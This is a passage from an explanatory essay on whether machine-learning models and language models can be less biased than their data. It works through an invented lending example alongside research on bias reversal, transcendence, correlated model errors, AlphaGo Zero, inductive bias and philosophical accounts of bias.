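A quarter of 80% is 20%, so $H_2$ also implies that 60% of the records will show a repayment. Both hypotheses make the actual records, $D$, equally probable. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the agent's credence in $H_2$ after seeing the records is

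$$P(H_2 \mid D) = \frac{0.5 \times P(D \mid H_2)}{0.5 \times P(D \mid H_1) + 0.5 \times P(D \mid H_2)} = 0.5$$

The agent's credences do not change. Its estimate of the repayment rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is high enough for the bank to lend.

This agent still expects 60% of B's *records* to show a repayment, but it has a separate probability that the borrowers will repay. The bank's model has only one number for B. Training fits that number to the clerks' entries, and the bank then uses it to predict whether the borrowers will repay.

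The estimate depends on how much the agent trusted the records to begin with:

| Credence that the records are right | Estimate for B | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | lend |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | lend |

If these are the only two hypotheses, an estimate of 0.6 is right only for an agent that is certain the clerks' records are accurate. The model's defenders could answer that it was told nothing about the clerks. That does not justify certainty, but the answer has some force, because a general doubt about records need not change the estimate. The clerks could also have erred in B's favour. Suppose a third hypothesis, $H_3$, on which borrowers in B repay at 40% and the clerks recorded a third of the defaults as repayments, so that the records again show 60%. An agent with a credence of one half in $H_1$ and one quarter in each of the others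 would estimate 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, which is 0.6. The agent needs a reason to think that errors in one direction are more likely or larger than errors in the other before it moves away from 0.6.

Such reasons are often available. Suppose someone recorded as a defaulter complains that he paid, and the agent thinks such a complaint is ten times as likely under $H_2$ as under $H_1$. If the agent started with equal credences in those two hypotheses, its credence in $H_2$ rises to 10/11 and its estimate to 0.78. The bank's model has no input for a complaint, and its training procedure has no way to use one.

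Doubts about the source can make it irrational not to check, even when they don't change the estimate. If the bank has equal credence in $H_1$ and $H_2$, lending and refusing both have an expected value of zero. If it first learned which hypothesis is true, it would lend under $H_2$ and make €100,000 on its next 1,000 applicants from B, and it would refuse them under $H_1$ and make nothing. That knowledge is therefore worth €50,000. With a credence of 5% in $H_2$, as at the 100 banks, it is worth €5,000.

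Checking the records could take little work. Under $H_1$ all 400 recorded defaults in B are genuine, and under $H_2$ half of them are really repayments. A single payment slip from a supposed defaulter would rule out $H_1$. If the bank traced ten defaults and found that all were genuine, it could all but dismiss $H_2$, under which the probability of that result is about one in a thousand. A bank that had some doubt about its clerks and did not check ten files was therefore more negligent than unlucky.

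Russell and Norvig also expect a rational agent to learn what it can to make up for mistaken prior knowledge. They contrast it with the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and inspects the burrow before bringing the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it will do this dozens of times. The bank's model is built on the similar assumption that the records are right. Retraining would not correct that assumption, because the bank no longer lends to anyone in B.

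The text used to pretrain language models includes retractions, reports of fraud and arguments about who can be trusted, so the problem is less a lack of evidence about sources than how training uses that evidence. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, and knowing that a source is unreliable helps to predict that source's next false statement. A language model can therefore learn a great deal about which sources are wrong and still reproduce their errors, and sometimes also behaviour that its training text labels as biased.

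### Accurate generalisations that mislead

A believer can also reach wrong conclusions from accurate records. The Cambridge philosopher Jessie Munton came to this problem through research on vision. The light that reaches the eye is not enough to establish what is out there, so the visual system guesses the rest from past experience. In *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, Hear This Idea's write-up of a podcast interview, she describes cases in which the system does this as well as it can, but the result looks like prejudice because its past experience was skewed.

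Munton's *Perceptual Skill And Social Structure* asks what is wrong with beliefs that rest on such experiences. These beliefs can meet the usual tests of justification, which are fit with the evidence and reliability of the process. She argues that it is hard to find the flaw by looking only at the individual, because the problem lies in unjust social structures, which "gerrymander" the regularities that people encounter. This supports the idea that a believer can respond properly to a misleading environment, but it also implies that judging the believer favourably leaves out something important. In *Bias in a Biased System*, Munton argues that standard tests of justification can't distinguish prejudiced vision from the weighting that all vision depends on. She proposes evaluating vision as a skill, against several goals that may compete.

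Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that some accurate beliefs are still flawed. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, the range of circumstances in which it can be extended to new cases. The interview illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which most Dalmatians in the UK are infertile because their owners had them spayed. A dog owner who reads only that most are infertile might decide that her own Dalmatian doesn't need to be spayed. The statistic is accurate, but she wrongly assumes that it holds for a dog that hasn't had the operation.

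The same mistake is possible at a bank with perfect records. Suppose that everyone in A has a secure job and 80% repay, while B is split evenly:

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| A, secure job | 1,000 | 800 |
| B, secure job | 500 | 400 |
| B, insecure job | 500 | 200 |

The overall repayment rate for B really is 60%, and a model given only the group letter is right to predict it. But borrowers from B with secure jobs repay as often as borrowers from A. If job security explains the whole difference, a law that gave everyone in B a secure job would raise the group's rate to 80%. A bank that attributed the 60% rate to what people in B are like would be wrong about the law's effect, even though its records were accurate.

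Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, build on Munton's work and propose a stricter rule. They argue that we are justified in projecting a social statistic only if we can explain why it holds. Heated copper expands under a very wide range of conditions, so we can safely expect the next piece to expand. Social regularities depend much more on background conditions, and predictions can themselves change those conditions. A teacher who expects pupils to do badly may cause them to do badly. Similarly, if people in B need loans to start businesses or train for better work, refusing them loans could help keep them in insecure jobs and keep the 60% figure accurate.

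Requiring a full explanation for every forecast seems excessive. The bank could predict next month's repayments in B fairly well without knowing the cause of the 60% rate, as long as nothing relevant changed. But without some idea of the cause, it would not know which changes were relevant. The requirement is therefore much more reasonable for a model that will run for years, or whose decisions affect the people it makes predictions about.

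Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that matching one's beliefs to the evidence may help a person know how the world is but hinder them from learning how it could be. If she is right, even an ideal response to accurate records can limit what a person knows.

### Procedure, network or deployed system

Anyone who calls "the model" rational has to say what the term refers to. Russell and Norvig distinguish an agent's function, an abstract table that pairs every possible history of perceptions with an action, from the program that implements it. Russell and Subramanian apply their standard to programs because designers control programs, and they treat the measure of success as external to the agent. A learned model involves at least two programs, one that does the training and one that the training produces, and the second usually runs inside a larger system.

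The training procedure is the natural thing to assess for its response to evidence, because it received the 2,000 records. It found the numbers that best fit them, but the bank gave it no way to represent doubt about the clerks, and it stopped running once it had found those numbers.

The fitted network is a poorer candidate for rationality. In the bank example, it only returns 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and it no longer has access to the records. Whether 0.6 was a reasonable number to store depends on how it got there, which is a fact about the training. If we treat the 0.6 as built-in knowledge, refusing applicants from B is the best action given that knowledge, but we could say the same of a network whose number for B someone had typed in at random.

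The deployed system includes the network, the cut-off, any instructions, and the tools and staff that supply further information, so it could gather more evidence before acting. A system that investigated ten recorded defaults before refusing a whole group could behave far more sensibly than one that didn't, even if both used the same network.

The difference is greater for language models, because their operators can supply new evidence during use. An operator might state in the instructions that clerks recorded a quarter of B's repayments as defaults. A capable chatbot could then divide 0.6 by 0.75 and answer 0.8, with no change to its network. An operator could also tell it to accept the file without question, and it would then ignore doubts that the same network could have taken into account. A verdict on one deployment may therefore not apply to another that uses the same network.

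The relevant unit may be larger still. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people often form and keep bad beliefs in an importantly rational way, and that good thinking is distributed across agents. At the bank, the clerks have the payment slips, the borrowers know whether they paid, and the analysts know how the model works, but none of them has all of this information. If the bank let refused applicants see and dispute the records behind the decision, they could supply the evidence that the training procedure lacked.

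## The view that a model can be less biased than its data

A bank that knows how its clerks went wrong can correct for their mistakes, but some researchers claim that a model can be less biased than the people behind its data even without such correction. This can happen when prejudice affects which cases are recorded but not how accurately, when many people's errors cancel out, or when the outcomes do not depend on anyone's judgement.

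### Prejudiced searches and a lenient model

In *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, the economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) asked whether Mayson's common slogan, "bias in, bias out", holds for data from police searches.

In their model, an officer decides whether to search a pedestrian for contraband. The officer sees some facts that go into the record, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop, and others that usually do not, such as how the person behaves. Finding contraband is worth 1 and a search costs $c$, so an unprejudiced officer searches anyone whose probability of carrying contraband is at least $c$. A prejudiced officer gets an extra benefit $\tau$ from searching members of one group, and therefore searches them whenever

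$$P(\text{contraband} \mid \text{everything the officer sees}) \ge c - \tau$$

A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband from the recorded facts, including the person's group. The training data have selective labels, because they show who carried contraband only among the people officers searched.

Suppose a group has 1,000 members who look identical in the records. Half of them look nervous, and 40% of that half carry contraband. The other half look calm, and 10% of them carry contraband. A search is worthwhile if the probability of finding contraband is at least 30%. Unprejudiced officers search the 500 nervous people and find contraband on 200 of them. Nervousness is not in the records, so the model predicts 40% for everyone in the group. Officers prejudiced enough to search at a probability of 10% search all 1,000 people and find contraband on 250, so the model predicts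 25%.

If the police now search whenever the model's prediction reaches 30%, they will search the whole group when the model was trained on the unprejudiced officers' data, but nobody in it when the model was trained on the prejudiced officers' data.

Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. Their first theorem is that as officers become more prejudiced against a group, the model's predictions for that group fall or stay the same, while its predictions for everyone else do not change. A prejudiced officer searches members of the group on weaker suspicion. The extra people searched are less likely to carry contraband than those the officer would have searched anyway, so they lower the rate at which searches of the group find contraband.

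The theorem does not show that the model treats the groups equally. If a second group had the same mix of nervous and calm people, but the officers treated it without prejudice, the model would predict 40% for that group and 25% for the group that suffered the prejudice, although both carry contraband equally often. The police would then search everyone in the second group and nobody in the first, so the officers' prejudice would have produced a bias in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the model is fair. They argue only that if it is unfair to the group that suffered the prejudice after training on prejudiced searches, it would have been even more unfair to that group after training on unprejudiced ones.

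### Predicting the search instead of the contraband

The result depends on what the model learns to predict. The data scientist could train it to predict whom the officers searched, or could count everyone they did not search as innocent. With the same 1,000 people, the model's predictions would be as follows:

| What the model predicts | Unprejudiced officers | Officers who search everyone |
|---|---|---|
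| Contraband, among people searched | 40% | 25% |
| A search, among everyone | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband, among everyone | 20% | 25% |

Rambachan and Roth's other two theorems cover the last two rows. In both, the predictions for the group rise or stay the same as officers become more prejudiced, so the model inherits the bias. Both approaches are fairly common. Developers of hiring software often train it on recruiters' decisions, and in some medical applications they treat a missing diagnosis as a negative one. Mayson's arrest data resemble the last row, because someone the police never stop has no arrest and so looks innocent in the records.

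"Inherits" here refers to the direction of the change. The true rate of contraband in the group is 25%, so in the last row the prejudiced officers' data give the correct rate, while the unprejudiced officers' data give a rate that is too low. A model can therefore inherit bias in this sense and become more accurate.

In the case of bias reversal, prejudice changes only which people are in the data. In the other two cases, it makes the outcome that the model learns to predict differ from the outcome of interest. The clerks' mistakes at the invented bank have the same effect, so bias reversal does not help group B. Rambachan and Roth assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, and they note that officers who planted evidence on African Americans, or ignored evidence against white people, would violate this assumption.

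A prejudiced loan officer would have a different effect on a model than a careless clerk. Suppose that half of B's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance, and that a loan officer can tell them apart from an interview that leaves no record. An unprejudiced officer with the bank's cut-off of 70% lends to all of them, and 80% repay. An officer who demands 80% from members of B lends only to the better half, and 90% repay. A model trained on the prejudiced officer's loans can't tell the two halves apart, so it predicts 0.9 for everyone in B. This favours B but is less accurate, since it is 10 percentage points above the group's average. Rambachan and Roth distinguish these two effects, and show that in lending and hiring, more prejudice can increase a model's statistical bias in favour of the group it harmed. Some hiring tests of language models have also found gaps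 that favour groups employers have tended to reject, though selective labels need not be the cause.

The same reasoning applies when an officer lowers the lending standard to help B. Some loans will go to weaker applicants, whose defaults reduce B's average repayment rate, and the model will then score B's applicants lower.

### Assumptions and a simulation with New York records

Bias reversal requires selective labels, officers who apply a different standard to one group, and information that officers use but do not record. If the records included nervousness, a model trained on searches of everyone would predict 40% for nervous people and 10% for calm ones. Searching additional calm people would then not change the prediction for nervous ones.

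Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers judge each person's risk correctly, although they prove that the result still holds under some kinds of random error. Their officers prefer to search one group. Officers who act on a false stereotype, or who judge one group's risk less precisely, might produce different results. Rambachan and Roth give the model unlimited data and do not adjust it for how officers chose whom to search.

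Removing the group from the model's inputs changes nothing if it can be inferred exactly from the other recorded facts. If it can be inferred only roughly, the result can fail. Suppose prejudiced officers make most of their extra searches of one group in a district where most residents belong to the other group. Those searches lower the model's predictions for everyone in the district, which mostly benefits the other group.

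To see whether the theorems hold in realistic data, Rambachan and Roth used records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme. From 2008 to 2013 the police recorded more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. Rambachan and Roth treated the officer's recorded reason for each stop, such as a suspicious object, as information that the officer had and the model lacked. They used one part of the searches to estimate each person's risk. In the other part, they treated people whose estimated risk fell below a threshold as if officers had never searched them. They simulated prejudice by setting a lower threshold for African Americans than for white people. They always kept half of the searches, and varied the African American share of those from 80% to 95%.

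As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained to predict contraband from the remaining searches placed fewer African Americans in the top half of predicted risk. A model placed more of them there if it was trained to predict searches or to treat unsearched people as innocent. This is good evidence that the mechanism works with a realistic mix of ages, places and reasons, but it is not evidence that a model trained on the real records would be lenient to African Americans, because Rambachan and Roth added the prejudice themselves and real officers had already chosen everyone in their data.

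### Outplaying the players

A different argument concerns data that contain many people's mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that only imitates experts can do better than the best of them, which they call "transcendence".

They first prove that plain imitation is not enough. Suppose that $k$ experts each answer an equal share of the questions on every topic. Given unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss assigns each answer $y$ to a question $x$ the average of the probabilities with which the experts give it:

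$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the model then picks its answers at random with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. For example, if three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time.

But a model need not pick answers with the probabilities it learned. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly a language model favours its most probable answers. At temperature $T$, the model normally raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the model gives the more probable answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, it almost always gives the answer that the experts favour most, as if they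 had voted.

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, while the other 60% are spread evenly over ten blunders. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, it plays the best move almost every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 6%.

The arithmetic is similar for judges who decide the same cases. If three judges are each right in 60% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. The majority is right in about 75% of cases with 11 such judges and about 98% with 101. This is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Prejudices can cancel in the same way if some judges favour one group and some another.

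Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on the text of games from the website Lichess, without showing them the board or the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They then had the models play the chess program Stockfish at different temperatures. At the lowest temperature, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player whose games they had seen. The model with a cap of 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on.

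Most of the gain came from a few important positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players in its training data made mistakes that were too similar. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who sometimes slips, but occasional slips don't explain the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. In support, they found that players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose. However, they could measure variety only in positions that occur often, and they had only three models to compare. They also stress that the method removes errors and does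 not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Errors that people share

A vote removes an error only if most of the voters avoid it. Suppose a model learns from loan officers' decisions, and 60% of the officers would refuse a qualified applicant from group B. The model refuses such an applicant 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost every time at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature improved the chess models, but here it amplifies the officers' prejudice, much as the bank's cut-off enlarged the gap in its records.

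Adding voters does not solve the problem. If every judge relies on the same handbook, and the handbook gives the wrong answer in 20% of cases, the majority cannot be right in more than 80% of them, however many judges vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated votes are worth:

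$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. If $\rho$ is 0.3, eight votes count as much as about 2.6 independent ones, and even a million count as much as only about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that, under persistent positive correlation, the variance of the average vote never shrinks to zero. Making the errors less alike can be hard. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that asking one model to use a different strategy for each attempt, such as working backwards, did not bring the expected improvement.

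Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions about it, and they studied what a model can do in that case. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each believed a mix of true and false claims about them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Voting worked very well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 such experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

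When errors are not independent, a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer might be right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor the reverse, so that each is right 60% of the time overall. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that imitates the text will be right about each subject 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. The model beats both of them overall without a low temperature because each writes more about their own subject, whereas Zhang and colleagues had assumed that everyone contributes equally to every topic. If the lawyer instead wrote 80% of the medical text and the doctor 80% of the legal text, the model would be right only 42% of the time.

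Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. Models reached almost perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. This may explain why a language model can be better informed about law and medicine than most of the people who wrote its training text. The result gives less reason to expect a model to be free of those people's prejudices, because people who know little about a social group may write a lot about it.

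Modern language models often make the same errors, so asking several of them the same question is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

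Choosing models whose errors differ helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they gave 0.86 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

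### Outcomes that need no human judge

A model can avoid errors its teachers share if something other than a person determines which answers are right. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search through possible continuations usually found better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual winner. The rules of Go determine the winner, so no human opinion entered the training data.

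After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert players' moves. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of its own training. Silver and colleagues had warned that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some previously unknown sequences of moves in the corners of the board.

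AlphaGo Zero avoided human data altogether rather than overcoming bias in it. A mathematical proof from November 2026 is closer to the case of a model that learns from fallible people. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials. It implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. People tried for years to prove it, and Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

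A start-up, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), then proved the conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. Aaronson wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because Lean had verified it and other experts had gone through it and understood it.

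The proof draws heavily on ideas from several mathematicians. But Lean checks only the logic, so a false belief common among mathematicians could not have made it accept an invalid step. People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. The result also goes beyond the removal of errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, because no expert had a proof for the model to imitate.

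Developers use similar checks in *post-training*, the training that shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. They can reward a model for a program that passes its tests or for a correct sum. The reward depends on whether the answer works, so a mistake gets no reward, even if it is common in the pretraining text.

### Why most social judgements lack such a check

A check has to be independent of whatever caused the original error, even when the outcome is as clear-cut as whether a borrower repays. If the bank lent to 100 randomly chosen applicants from B, it would expect to lose €10,000 at its own estimate of 0.6. About 80 of the borrowers would actually repay, and the bank would make about €10,000. But if the same clerks recorded the results in the same way, the bank would count only about 60 repayments and conclude that its estimate had been right. To find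 the error, it would need to count repayments from payment slips instead of the clerks' entries.

Selective labels cause a further problem. AlphaGo Zero could try a bad move, lose, and start again with almost no consequences, but a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial, and it cannot release dangerous people at random to find out. Many outcomes also take years to appear, and the decision may affect them, as when a refused loan keeps someone in insecure work.

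Other judgements have no agreed right answer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs. To measure the models' errors, they rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and treated these ratings as correct, though they noted that such ratings are subjective. If the human raters in such a test share a prejudice, a model with the same prejudice will look more accurate than one without it.

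A language model judge is not an independent check either. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It also underrated more accurate models by marking their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Even a good check on a model's predictions may cover only part of a decision. A firm that forecasts how many hours its applicants will work can compare the forecasts with the hours its employees later worked. But that comparison cannot show whether the firm should reject people who are likely to take parental leave.

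## The view that "unbiased" has meaning only relative to a standard

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that every claim about bias compares something with a standard, so someone who calls a model unbiased has not made a complete claim until they name the standard. For example, if a firm forecasts applicants' working hours perfectly and then rejects likely parents, its forecast is unbiased relative to the hours people work, but many people would call its hiring rule biased relative to a norm about how employers should treat parents. These judgements are compatible because they use different standards. Part of the support for this view comes from learning theory, in which one kind of bias is necessary for learning and another can make estimates more accurate.

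### Why a learner needs some bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program without bias cannot learn anything beyond its examples. He used "bias" to mean inductive bias, which is any basis for choosing among generalisations that fit the examples equally well.

Suppose a lender records whether each borrower has a secure job and whether they have savings. The records are correct, borrowers of the same kind always behave in the same way, and the lender has seen three of the four kinds:

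| Secure job | Savings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | repaid |
| yes | no | repaid |
| no | yes | defaulted |
| no | no | not yet seen |

A rule assigns "repay" or "default" to each of the four kinds of borrower, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Only two fit the records. Under one, people repay only if they have a secure job; under the other, they also repay if they have no savings. The two rules differ only on the fourth kind of borrower, which the lender has not seen, so a learner that considers only fit with the records has no way to predict whether those borrowers will repay.

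The same difficulty arises in a bigger problem. With three yes-or-no facts, there are eight kinds of borrower and 256 possible rules. Once the lender has seen five kinds, eight rules remain, and for each unseen kind, four of them predict repayment and four predict default. Seeing a sixth kind cuts the number of rules to four, but these still split evenly on each of the two remaining kinds, so the learner can look up cases it has seen but has no way to predict new ones.

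Most people would choose the rule about secure jobs, because it is simpler. They might also reason that savings do not make people less likely to repay, which excludes the other rule. Mitchell counted simplicity and factual knowledge of the subject as useful biases. He also included knowledge about the source of the data. The invented bank lacks this kind of knowledge about its clerks.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out the limits of this argument. A learner that uses knowledge of its subject is biased only compared with one that treats all rules that fit the data as equally good, and its choice may be exactly what its information supports. Mitchell's argument also doesn't show that more bias is better, or even that every bias is better than none. Of the eight rules that fit the five kinds of borrower already seen, one is right about all three unseen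 kinds and another is wrong about all three. A learner whose bias led it to the second rule would have done better to make no predictions. Nor does the argument show that prejudice against a group is unavoidable, although the slogan that all learning requires bias can give that impression.

### No free lunch

Computer scientists have proved more general results of this kind, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. A version that David Wolpert published in 1996 gives equal weight to every possible learning situation, and implies that all learners then have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen. For the lending problems, this means that

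$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{acc}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $F$ is the set of rules that fit the records, and $\text{acc}(A, f)$ is the share of unseen kinds that learner $A$ predicts correctly if $f$ is the true rule. A learner that prefers simple rules averages 50%, and so does one that prefers complicated rules or tosses a coin.

In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that giving every situation equal weight begs the question, because it assumes that the world is completely random. It is as if a coin toss decided how each kind of borrower behaves, so that the borrowers already seen reveal nothing about the rest. No learner could succeed in such a world, but we have little reason to think we live in one. In a weaker version of the theorem, which does not need equal weights, every learner has some possible distribution of data on which it will probably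 do badly. A learner's assumptions therefore have to suit the problem, and no useful set of assumptions suits every problem.

There are also positive guarantees for the common method of taking a restricted class of rules and choosing the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the class is simple enough and the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with enough examples this method will probably find a rule about as good as the best in the class, whatever the distribution is. But the best rule in the class may still be poor if the builder chose a class that does not suit the problem.

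Sterkenburg's main example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It learned from zip codes on letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each picture had 16 by 16 pixels, so even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible pictures, or about 10⁷⁷. Any training set would lack almost all of them. The network could still learn because handwritten digits are far from random, though its builders noted that it made mistakes on styles of handwriting that were missing from the training set.

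### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Statistical bias can reduce error, although it isn't necessary for learning. Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity whose true value is 1, using an instrument whose readings average 1 and have a *variance*, or average squared distance from their mean, of 4. If the laboratory uses one reading without adjustment as its estimate, the estimate is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 4.

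Now suppose it halves the reading. The estimate is 0.5 on average, so it has a bias of −0.5, but halving the readings divides their variance by four. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} = (-0.5)^2 + 1 = 1.25$$

The biased estimate has less than a third of the unbiased estimate's error, even though the instrument has no systematic fault.

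Halving helps only because the true value is small compared with the noise. If the true value were 10, the halved estimate would have an error of 25 + 1 = 26, while the unbiased estimate's error would still be 4. Halving gives the smaller error only for true values between about −3.5 and 3.5, so someone who halves the reading is assuming that the true value lies in that range. The advantage also disappears with more data. If the true value is 1 and the laboratory averages more than 12 readings, the average itself has a smaller error than half the average.

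Developers often accept some statistical bias on purpose. Danks and London (2017) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that a biased estimator can be much more reliable than an unbiased one when samples are small, and that common methods of stopping a model from fitting the noise in its data introduce bias for this reason.

The invented bank might face the same choice. Suppose it has correct records on just four borrowers from a third group, C, whose true repayment rate is 95%. The share of the four who repaid is an unbiased estimate of this rate, with a mean squared error of about 0.0119. If the bank instead used the midpoint between that share and group A's rate of 80%, its estimate would be 7.5 percentage points too low on average, but the mean squared error would fall to about 0.0086. People in C could fairly complain that this method consistently underrates them, even though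 the bank could fairly defend it for its lower error. Correct records don't settle this disagreement, because "unbiased" and "optimal" refer to different goals.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral, legal or other. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the proportions ought to be and on how the imbalance arose. Danks and London think an imbalance against women is more likely to reflect discrimination, given the history of employment, but the percentages alone cannot show whether it does.

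They also describe a case in which developers might deliberately skew their training data. Suppose a model's predictions will help decide who receives health care, and care is currently distributed unjustly. Because the predictions will affect the population's future, a model trained on accurate data could help preserve the injustice. The developers might therefore train it on data that show the distribution they want. This would make the model biased relative to the facts so that it could be unbiased relative to a moral standard.

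If B's repayment rate really were 60% because employers had kept people in B in insecure jobs, the bank could try this by editing the records to show 80%. The model would then approve everyone in B. But the bank would expect to make an average of €100 per loan and would instead lose €100, and 400 of every 1,000 borrowers would default, which could harm them too. The bank could make the same loans by leaving the prediction at 0.6 and lowering the cut-off for B, and it would then know how much the policy cost. Danks and London allow for this kind of correction, in which the person or system using a prediction compensates for its bias.

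A separate cut-off for B would explicitly use group membership, which the law might forbid. When a protected characteristic carries useful information, using it may violate a legal or moral standard, and ignoring it departs from a statistical one. Danks and London conclude that no model can be unbiased by every standard in such a case. They also imagine that sex correlates with a trait that is relevant to job performance and unobjectionable to use, but hard to measure. They leave open whether an employer could then use sex as a proxy for the trait.

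### Genuine norms and consistent mistakes

Anyone can supply a standard under Danks and London's definition. Kelly (2022) is more demanding. He holds in *Bias* that objectionable biases are systematic departures from *genuine* norms or standards of correctness, and a bank does not create a genuine norm just by writing a policy.

The departure also has to be systematic. Kelly imagines an incompetent basketball referee who has to decide who committed a foul when a defender moves into an attacker's path. The referee blames one player or the other at random, whichever team is defending. He makes many mistakes but isn't biased.

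Kelly's account helps explain why people disagree about who is biased. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, applies it to the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. People usually find that their own conduct fits the norms they accept, and they judge others by the same norms, which the others may reject. Opinions about the facts also affect these judgements. Someone who believes that 60% of borrowers in B repay will think a prediction of 0.8 is biased in B's favour, while someone who knows about the clerks will think 0.6 is biased against B.

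One difficulty for the account is that some systematic mistakes do not seem to be biases. Kelly's own example is a person who always makes the same sort of error in long division, and Johnson's is someone who consistently pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a referee who always blames the attacker when the defender moves into the attacker's path, although under the rules the defender is at fault. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so the reviewer considers him incompetent but unbiased.

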